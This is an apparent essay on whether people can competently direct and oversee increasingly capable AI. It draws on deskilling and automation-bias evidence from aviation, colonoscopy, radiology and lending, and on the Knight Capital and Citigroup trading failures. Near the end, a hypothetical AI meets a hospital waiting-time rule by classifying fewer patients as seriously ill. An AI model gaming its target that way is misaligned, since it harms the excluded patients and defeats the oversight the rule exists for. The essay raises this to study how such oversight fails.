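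Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over twenty airlines, 30% of which admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents wrote that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights, and that pilots avoid it for fear that flight-data monitoring will show them straying from the normal limits. Less experienced pilots, who presumably need the practice most, tend to get less of it.

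The survey asked managers and chief pilots for their opinions and didn't test anyone's flying, so it is weak evidence of a crisis in skill. Halldale reports a separate analysis of one airline's flight data, in which 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder too much after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings weren't necessarily bad.

Pilots who turn off the autopilot while keeping the computer's map practise handling the aircraft, but get little practice at navigation or diagnosing faults, the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest practising those skills separately, perhaps on computer-based simulators. They would also like pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubt that people can do this much better than they do now, because it is hard to keep thinking about a machine that seldom fails.

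Practice also needs to include surprises. Air France's simulator exercises followed a script that the pilots more or less knew, so the exercises didn't expose them to the shock of a real failure. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. Pilots also can't always tell which skills they need to practise. Lubold and colleagues found that what pilots thought they had done sometimes differed from what they did, and recommended training them to assess themselves.

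### Safer flights with less practised pilots

Flying became much safer as automation spread. EASA credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement, because it makes routine work more precise and leaves fewer opportunities for error. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) also credits it with a significant contribution. Leonidov, who wants pilots to fly by hand more often, still accepts in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that automation improves safety overall. Aircraft and training improved over the same period, so automation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

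Some loss of skill may be acceptable if automation prevents enough dangerous situations. Suppose that without automation, pilots meet 100 dangerous situations in every million flights and mishandle 2% of them, causing two accidents. With automation, they meet only ten, but they are out of practice and mishandle 10% of them, causing one accident. The number of accidents has halved, even though pilots are five times as likely to mishandle each dangerous situation.

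This works only if emergencies become rarer faster than pilots get worse at handling them, and if each accident does no more harm than before. The second condition is plausible for airliners, since automation doesn't put more people on an aircraft, but less so for AI systems. If a system proves reliable in one hospital, people may let it run twenty, so that a single mistake affects many more patients. Total harm could then increase even as failures become rarer.

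### What pilots can tell us about directing AI

Of the three parts of competence to direct, noticing bad results seems the most fragile in the cockpit, if that includes following events closely enough to find out what has gone wrong. The pilots in Casner's study usually noticed when an instrument behaved oddly. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight without being prompted, and checking a doubtful reading before it misled them. Similarly, a hospital director might notice a strange monthly figure but not think to ask for the seriously ill patients' waiting times separately.

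The skill of giving instructions may decline less if people use it often, though the trouble with holding patterns shows that this has limits. The pilot studies provide almost no evidence about choosing aims, because airline pilots rarely have to do it. Nearly everyone agrees that the aircraft should land safely at the right airport, whereas a hospital has to choose which patients to treat first, and people disagree about that choice.

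Practice by hand would also achieve less with superhuman AI. Pilots can fly an aircraft well enough to take over from the autopilot, and turning it off helps them maintain that skill. If an AI system schedules a hospital better than any human expert, a director who turns it off for a day will practise a worse way of scheduling, and patients may be worse off. The director might learn more about the hospital but still couldn't follow the system's reasoning.

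Pilots can compare one altimeter with another, and the aircraft's true altitude determines which is right. A hospital director may have no independent measure of a good schedule, especially if the AI system also compiles the performance figures. An autopilot often disconnects with a loud warning when it reaches its limits, while an AI system may keep producing plausible plans after it has gone wrong.

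In other ways the director is better off than the pilots. Waiting times usually change over days or weeks, which leaves time to consult a statistician. An AI system could also explain in plain language why it needs a human decision, which the displays on Air France 447 did not do. But pilots must pass regular checks to keep flying, so their airlines may discover that a skill has faded. A hospital that never tests how its director performs without the AI system might not find out until the director had approved a harmful plan.

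## Does human review still help when the machine is better? Evidence from clinics

Medicine is a closer match than aviation for a hospital director in charge of a superhuman system. Airline pilots can fly well enough to take over from an autopilot, but doctors have begun to work with AI systems that outperform them at parts of their job, so a doctor who steps in may make the result worse. Doctors may lose skill by working with AI, and even those who keep their skill may be a poor check on a system that is better than they are.

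### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some hospitals use AI that analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so this share, the *adenoma detection rate*, is a standard measure of how well doctors perform colonoscopies.

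Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth.

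A comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the fall, because something else that changed between them might have caused it. In the second period, more of the patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what had been recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the two groups probably remain.

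The workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, as saying that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time.

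The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, and a doctor who hurries this stage is likely to miss more. AI would be to blame if the doctors hurried because they had got used to its help, but not if they hurried because the centres were busy. Even if AI was to blame, the doctors would need to slow down rather than retrain.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was still lower than the rate before they had the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual when working without it. Alternatively, patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both figures.

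Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the counts of adenomas and advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient, neither of which fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per patient, but the doctors found so few that the result is compatible with a fall of nearly half.

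Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be more a lapse of attention, like the mind-wandering of Casner's pilots, than a loss of knowledge.

In a published letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on a machine to spot growths may give more attention to other tasks, such as making sure they see the whole surface of the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

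### Later studies of the same skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

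| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, but this is only partly reassuring. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, and AI hadn't helped those doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last stage, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in that stage.

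Another difference is that the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once the AI is gone.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The detection rate in procedures without AI did not decline. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed in the same data that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, though the two groups of patients were the same size. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

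*Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Because AI mainly helps with small, subtle growths, they thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way nobody had measured. That is plausible, but such a difference could equally explain their own finding that skill held up, since the study did not assign patients at random.

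These studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a rapid and lasting loss of skill, but doctors may well pay less attention while they use AI regularly. The effects over a whole career are much less clear. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. None of the three colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had learned with AI from the start.

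### When the advice is wrong

Doctors who have kept their skills can still fail to use them when a machine offers an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

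| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than the experiment's twelve in forty, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

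AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In a study by Taib and colleagues, ten British radiology readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate was 39% with AI and 71% without it. This study was also small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and gave them six written cases with advice from a language model. For a randomly chosen group, the advice on three of the cases contained serious errors. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who got sound advice. The course did not prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

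People may defer to advice wherever it comes from. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it did about as much damage either way. But AI may add pressure of its own. Allan Tucker, another AI professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that a doctor who overrules a machine and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so it can feel safer to agree.

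### Doctor, machine or both

Doctors who sometimes follow bad advice can still do better with AI overall, because most of the advice is good. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan as usual. AI support also cut the radiologists' workload by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

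Evidence from colonoscopy is similar. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a randomised study of American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. But Zhou's hospital tried AI for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. The same outlet's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial at expert centres in which AI made no significant difference for patients with this inherited condition.

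These trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. To learn what the doctor contributes, researchers also have to test the AI alone. Goh and colleagues did this in 2024 with 50 doctors and six difficult written cases. Experts marked the reasoning without knowing whose it was. The typical score was 74% for doctors with ordinary reference sources, 76% for doctors who could also use the language model GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

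So the doctors had access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did, yet they gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some asked it poor questions or stuck to their first impression, but they did not test these explanations. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists also gave too little weight to AI predictions. Doctors can therefore trust a machine's wrong answers too much and still discount its correct ones.

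The same pattern appears outside medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When the people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount. Results varied widely, and most of the experiments used much simpler systems than today's.

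Suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's diagnoses, corrects 45% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. If the system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the doctor corrects 90 and spoils 40, which raises the total to 850. If a better system gets 980 right, the same doctor corrects 9 and spoils 49, which lowers the total to 940. Review reduces accuracy in the second case because the better system leaves fewer wrong diagnoses to correct and more right ones to spoil.

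In practice these rates would change. Doctors might overrule a reliable system less often, but its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If the nine that the doctor caught would each have killed someone, and the 49 spoiled answers each led only to an unnecessary blood test, the review would still be well worth having.

Review may work better in cancer screening because the AI marks a spot that a doctor can check at a glance, whereas to check a diagnosis she has to repeat much of the reasoning behind it. Sánchez proposes this explanation but notes that nobody has tested it. If it is right, designers can make human review more useful by breaking a system's conclusions into pieces that people can check quickly.

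Some systems diagnose much more accurately than doctors, at least in tests. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nori and colleagues tested Microsoft's system MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The test probably exaggerates the gap, because the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

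The comparison is between AI and physicians, so it doesn't show how well physicians would supervise the AI. At the lower of its two scores, MAI-DxO got 20 of every 100 cases wrong. A typical physician got 20 right, which might include all of the cases the AI missed or none of them. If there were no overlap, a reviewer with the same knowledge would have nothing to add. With complete overlap, the reviewer could correct every error, but only by knowing which 20 answers to change.

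Some failures are almost impossible to see in individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. The doctors who used it saw one alarm at a time, so they could not see these error rates. For the same reason, a hospital director who approves an AI system's decisions one by one may learn less than one who compares results for whole groups of patients.

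### Skills that doctors may no longer need

In a US survey cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Some of those skills may stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

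This is one surgeon's recollection, but the argument is sound when the new method also covers the emergencies that required the old skill. Until it does, some patients depend on a skill that fewer and fewer doctors have. Hospitals could reasonably let doctors' unaided skill at spotting adenomas fade if they had a backup for when the AI broke down and good evidence that it rarely missed anything important.

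But surgery differs from AI review in that a surgeon who can't do an open operation can usually still tell whether a keyhole operation has worked. A doctor who loses the ability to spot adenomas also loses a way of checking the AI, because they can't tell whether it has missed one, and the patient may not find out for years.

Hospitals would then need another way to find the AI's mistakes. They could track which patients later develop cancer, though that is slow. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would also reveal reviewers who approve everything. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording doctors' results with and without AI separately, and having doctors practise regularly without it.

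Such practice leaves some patients worse off if the AI really helps. Judging by the veterans' hospitals, about four more patients in every hundred would go home with an undetected adenoma. Simulated procedures avoid this, and van de Sande and colleagues would allow them. Keeping the skill this way makes sense while hospitals depend on doctors to catch what the AI misses, but it makes less sense if experience shows that doctors rarely catch anything.

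### What the clinician still has to decide

Better AI may make doctors' checks less useful, but someone still has to choose the aims, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't determine what the patient should do. Margondai and colleagues treat choosing aims as a separate ability.

Suppose an 80-year-old man has a slow-growing cancer. An AI system estimates that surgery would raise his chance of living another ten years from 50% to 55%, but that one in four men who have the operation become incontinent. These estimates may be better than any doctor's, but whether he should have the operation also depends on how much he values a slightly better chance of living longer and how much he would mind incontinence.

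The choice is the patient's, provided he has the legal capacity to make it. His doctor has to find out what matters to him and make sure he understands the risks. She also has to notice if the system recommends surgery only because its developers set it to maximise survival. She can do this without being able to diagnose the cancer herself, but she does need to understand what the percentages mean.

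AI might be better at these conversations too. Sánchez lists doctors' ability to draw out what patients want as an advantage over AI, but labels this an untested hypothesis. Even if a machine asked the questions, somebody would still need to be able to recognise when it was working towards the wrong aim.

Obermeyer and colleagues found such a case in an American system that picked out patients for extra care. Its developers had used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

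The system predicted costs well, as its developers had intended, so a doctor who checked its predictions would have found little wrong with them. The hospital director who judges an emergency department by its average wait makes the same kind of mistake as the developers in choosing what to measure. A doctor who knows how quickly a heart attack can kill might see the problem with that average, even if the AI is far better than she is at diagnosing heart attacks.

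## What happens when a wrong instruction is carried out at speed? Evidence from finance

In financial markets, computers carry out instructions much faster than anyone can read them, so a mistake can do most of its damage before people have worked out what is wrong. A doctor, by contrast, can usually review an AI system's diagnosis before anything happens to the patient. Researchers can also estimate whether staff at some lenders help when they overrule a model, because those lenders record how each loan turned out.

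### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

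Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 and stop once it had bought them all. The router still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares already bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even after the customer's order had been filled.

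In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it used the same switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

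When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. The faulty code handled only 212 customer orders, but in about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

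From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

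The staff left the router running while they looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders began to trigger it there too. This almost certainly increased the loss, though the SEC did not estimate by how much. Undoing the latest change is a common response to faulty software, and it would have helped if the new code had been the problem.

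On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the charges.

The failure at Knight Capital was a deployment error in simple software. Nobody at Knight had chosen a bad aim, and the router could not understand what it was doing. A capable AI might have noticed that the customers' orders were already filled and stopped to ask. The case is therefore not evidence of how a capable AI would respond to someone who lacks the competence to direct it.

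Knight's case shows how expensive it can be to diagnose a problem while a fast system is still running. Like the pilots in Casner's simulator, Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was. They would have done better to stop the router first and investigate afterwards. People who supervise a fast AI system would probably also do better to stop it first, especially if its workings are harder to understand than those of Knight's router.

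### A trader and 711 warnings

In May 2022, a trader at the bank Citigroup in London gave a wrong instruction and the machines carried it out, which makes this case closer to the problem of a bad order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes it in a *Final Notice* (2024). The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

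The order system responded with 711 warnings in a single window, which showed only the first 18 lines. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all without noticing the mistake. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window that showed the total value of the remaining order, $196 billion.

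Another automatic check removed $7 billion. The trading program was set to spread the remaining sales over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of orders while it ran. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken total. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

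The staff responsible for monitoring did little to help. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about the order and did not pass them on. A second team emailed that desk about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Asking the trader to confirm the order achieved nothing, even though the second window showed the total in plain figures. Someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may not read the next one. An AI system would better protect a careless principal by asking one question about what matters most, such as "Do you mean to sell 7,600 times as much as you did yesterday?"

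### Loan officers who could overrule a model

Knight's staff needed only to stop a machine, but overruling a model's judgment is harder because the person has to replace it with a better decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied people who overruled a model at a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses.

From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's AI model alone decided every loan application. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses, and the model rejected so many applications that the business no longer grew as the company wanted. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The model still analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then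 talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and can change any part of the recommendation.

Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. For each loan, they calculated the profit on the officer's terms and estimated what it would have been on the model's terms. They subtracted the second figure from the first and divided the result by the amount lent. Suppose an officer lends 200,000 yuan and the company makes 16,000, when it would have made 15,000 on the model's terms. The officer has added 1,000 yuan, or 0.5% of the loan.

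On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They approved larger loans than the model recommended, for longer and at lower interest rates. They did better than the model on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions cost much more than their best ones earned. Even after the researchers limited the most extreme values, the results ranged from a loss of 27% to a gain of 11%. A lender who increases a loan gains only the extra interest if the borrower repays, but can lose the extra money lent if the borrower doesn't.

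The average hides large differences between situations. The table shows how much more or less the officers contributed than they did on other loans.

| Situation | Difference, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The borrower's family would help to repay | +0.9 |
| The officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| The officer wrote long comments on the application | +0.5 |
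| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
| The officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| The officer approved the loan in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |

Officers helped most when they learned something the model didn't know. A pending lawsuit looks bad in a database, for example, but one officer found out that the applicant was the person suing. Officers did worse when a case was complicated, when they were tired, and when they had a reason to be generous.

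In July 2024, the company began judging officers as much by the share of their loans that went bad as by the number they approved. After that, what officers learned from applicants helped more, and coming from the same place as the borrower no longer had a clear effect. But complicated cases and tiredness did more harm than before. The new incentives seem to have made officers more careful without making them better at cases that were too hard for them.

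The estimate of the officers' average effect is weak. Nobody knows how borrowers would have behaved on the model's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have repaid the same share of a smaller, more expensive loan. The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so following its advice would have meant making no loan. The study also leaves out applications the officers refused, so it misses any losses they prevented and any good customers they turned away. It therefore can't show whether the company was better off with loan officers. The findings about when officers do well are more convincing, because they largely held up when the researchers estimated the model's profit differently.

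Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello and colleagues with firms that let customers pay later. Half of the firms got more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations, and their credit risk fell more than the other firms', especially with customers who had little public information about them. Two other studies, by Liu and by Jansen and colleagues, compared people with machines and found that the machines made better lending decisions. These results are compatible, because a person can make worse decisions than a machine overall and still improve the machine's decisions by adding facts it lacks.

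That advantage may not last. The officers had information the model lacked, partly because they had talked to the applicant, and an AI system that could hold that conversation might get the same information. People would then need another reason to overrule it, such as disagreement about whom the company should lend to.

### Thin evidence of lost skill

The lending study can't show whether working with a model makes people worse at judging loans. The officers were new, so they were not the people who assessed loans before 2021, and nobody tested them without the model. They often overruled its refusals, so they do not seem especially dependent on it. But the study covers only loans they approved, so it does not show how often they accepted a wrong refusal.

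Evidence about investors has the same weakness. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study that found that private investors trade more like professionals around the time companies discuss their quarterly results than they did before ChatGPT came out. They may understand the results better, or they may be acting on a chatbot's summary. Their trades look the same either way, as the two trainee accountants' tax returns did.

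Chen and colleagues also cite research on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, which found that financial analysts had made such tools part of their work and that this affected their forecasts. This is evidence that the analysts relied on the tools, but not that they relied on them too much or lost skill. The clearest example of lost skill in financial work is still the accountants who forgot routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, none of these studies of lenders, investors and analysts measured the same people's unaided judgment before and after they started using AI.

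Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed by the US Federal Reserve named AI as a risk to the financial system. But their concerns included cyberattacks and a fall in share prices, and a survey of concerns can't show that anyone's judgment has got worse.

### When many firms make the same mistake

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that traders who rely on AI models might behave like a herd. Suppose a hundred banks each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging a certain kind of loan. If their mistakes are independent, usually about five banks will get it wrong, and the chance that twenty or more do is less than one in a million. If all hundred use the same model, the average number of mistaken banks is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all hundred are wrong at once.

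If five out of a hundred banks are failing, they can sell their loans to the other ninety-five, but if all hundred are failing, they have nobody to sell to. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, applies an older version of this argument to private investors who use AI. Other people can protect themselves from these investors' mistakes by spreading their money across many investments, but this gives much less protection when the mistakes are correlated than when they are independent.

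Financial firms have come to depend on fewer suppliers. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the three largest suppliers provided 18% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms used in 2022, a share that later rose to 44%. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) warns of heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers. The ECB also found that firms can be exposed to the same risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

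Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily mean making the same mistakes, however. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If too many left at once, a fund that would otherwise have survived could fail. Some investors used *Q-learning*, which learns by trial and error which action pays best. Others were identical language models that reasoned from the same instructions.

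The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was sound. During training, staying in the fund had sometimes left them with nothing, while leaving always brought a small payment, so they learned to leave. They all made this mistake because they had learned from the same kind of experience.

The language models never left the fund when it was sound. When its condition was uncertain, some left and others stayed because they had different beliefs about what the rest would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and the models took the same action.

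These simulations covered one simple decision, so they can't show how real markets would behave. But they weaken the claim that identical models will always make identical mistakes. They also show that separate systems can go wrong together if they learn the same lesson, a danger that a regulator who only counted suppliers could miss.

The danger may also still be some way off in trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. People already make correlated mistakes because they copy one another and read the same news. Shared AI models would make this worse only if they were more alike than the people they replaced, or acted too fast for anyone to step in.

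### Limits, trading halts and the people who set them

Hard blocks are one of several financial safeguards that work even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. A *position limit* caps how much a trader or firm may hold. A *trading halt*, or circuit breaker, stops trading in a share or a whole market when prices move too far, which gives people time to find out why.

These safeguards can work even if the person giving the order isn't competent. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order while the trader still believed it was correct. But someone competent has to set the limits and make sure they work.

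At that morning's average pace, Knight would have reached its account's $2 million limit in about a second, but nobody had connected the limit to the router. The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send wrong orders. Its chief executive then signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's controls met the SEC's rule, but didn't notice that it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

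Citigroup's London desk rejected any single order above $2 billion. The mistaken sale covered 349 stocks at an average of about $1.3 billion each, so many of the orders fell below that limit. A hard limit on the total would have stopped the whole sale, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The bank had also raised another limit when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and had not since checked whether the higher limit was still suitable.

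Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could also help when AI investors all try to leave a market at once. Breeden raises the possibility of a similar control that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She thinks it is unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve everything AI agents do, which makes automatic limits more important. However, halts delay people who urgently need to sell their shares. They also give people time to fix a fault but don't fix it themselves. If Knight had halted its router and then put the same code back into service, the problem would have recurred.

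Limits work best against mistakes that produce an absurd number. Citigroup's order was more than 7,600 times too large, so almost any sensible limit on the total would have caught it. A loan officer who lends a little too much to a friend from home stays within every limit. A capable AI carrying out a foolish plan might too, if the harm appears in a figure nobody has thought to cap.

The hospital's board could protect its sickest patients by forbidding any schedule that makes a seriously ill person wait more than 90 minutes. This rule would block the plan to halve the average wait, which makes these patients wait 210 minutes, even if the director didn't understand averages. But the rule would protect only patients the hospital had classified as seriously ill. A system that pursued the director's target literally could obey the rule and still halve the average by classifying fewer people as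 seriously ill, so the board would also need a doctor to check who was being left out.

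## Do language-model assistants change how people judge?

Good judgment depends on admitting uncertainty, persisting with hard problems, and knowing what one cares about. Researchers have studied how AI assistants affect all three, but mostly in experiments that take less than an hour. These experiments show how people behave while they have an assistant or just after they lose it, but not whether their judgment has changed permanently.

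### Saying "I don't know"

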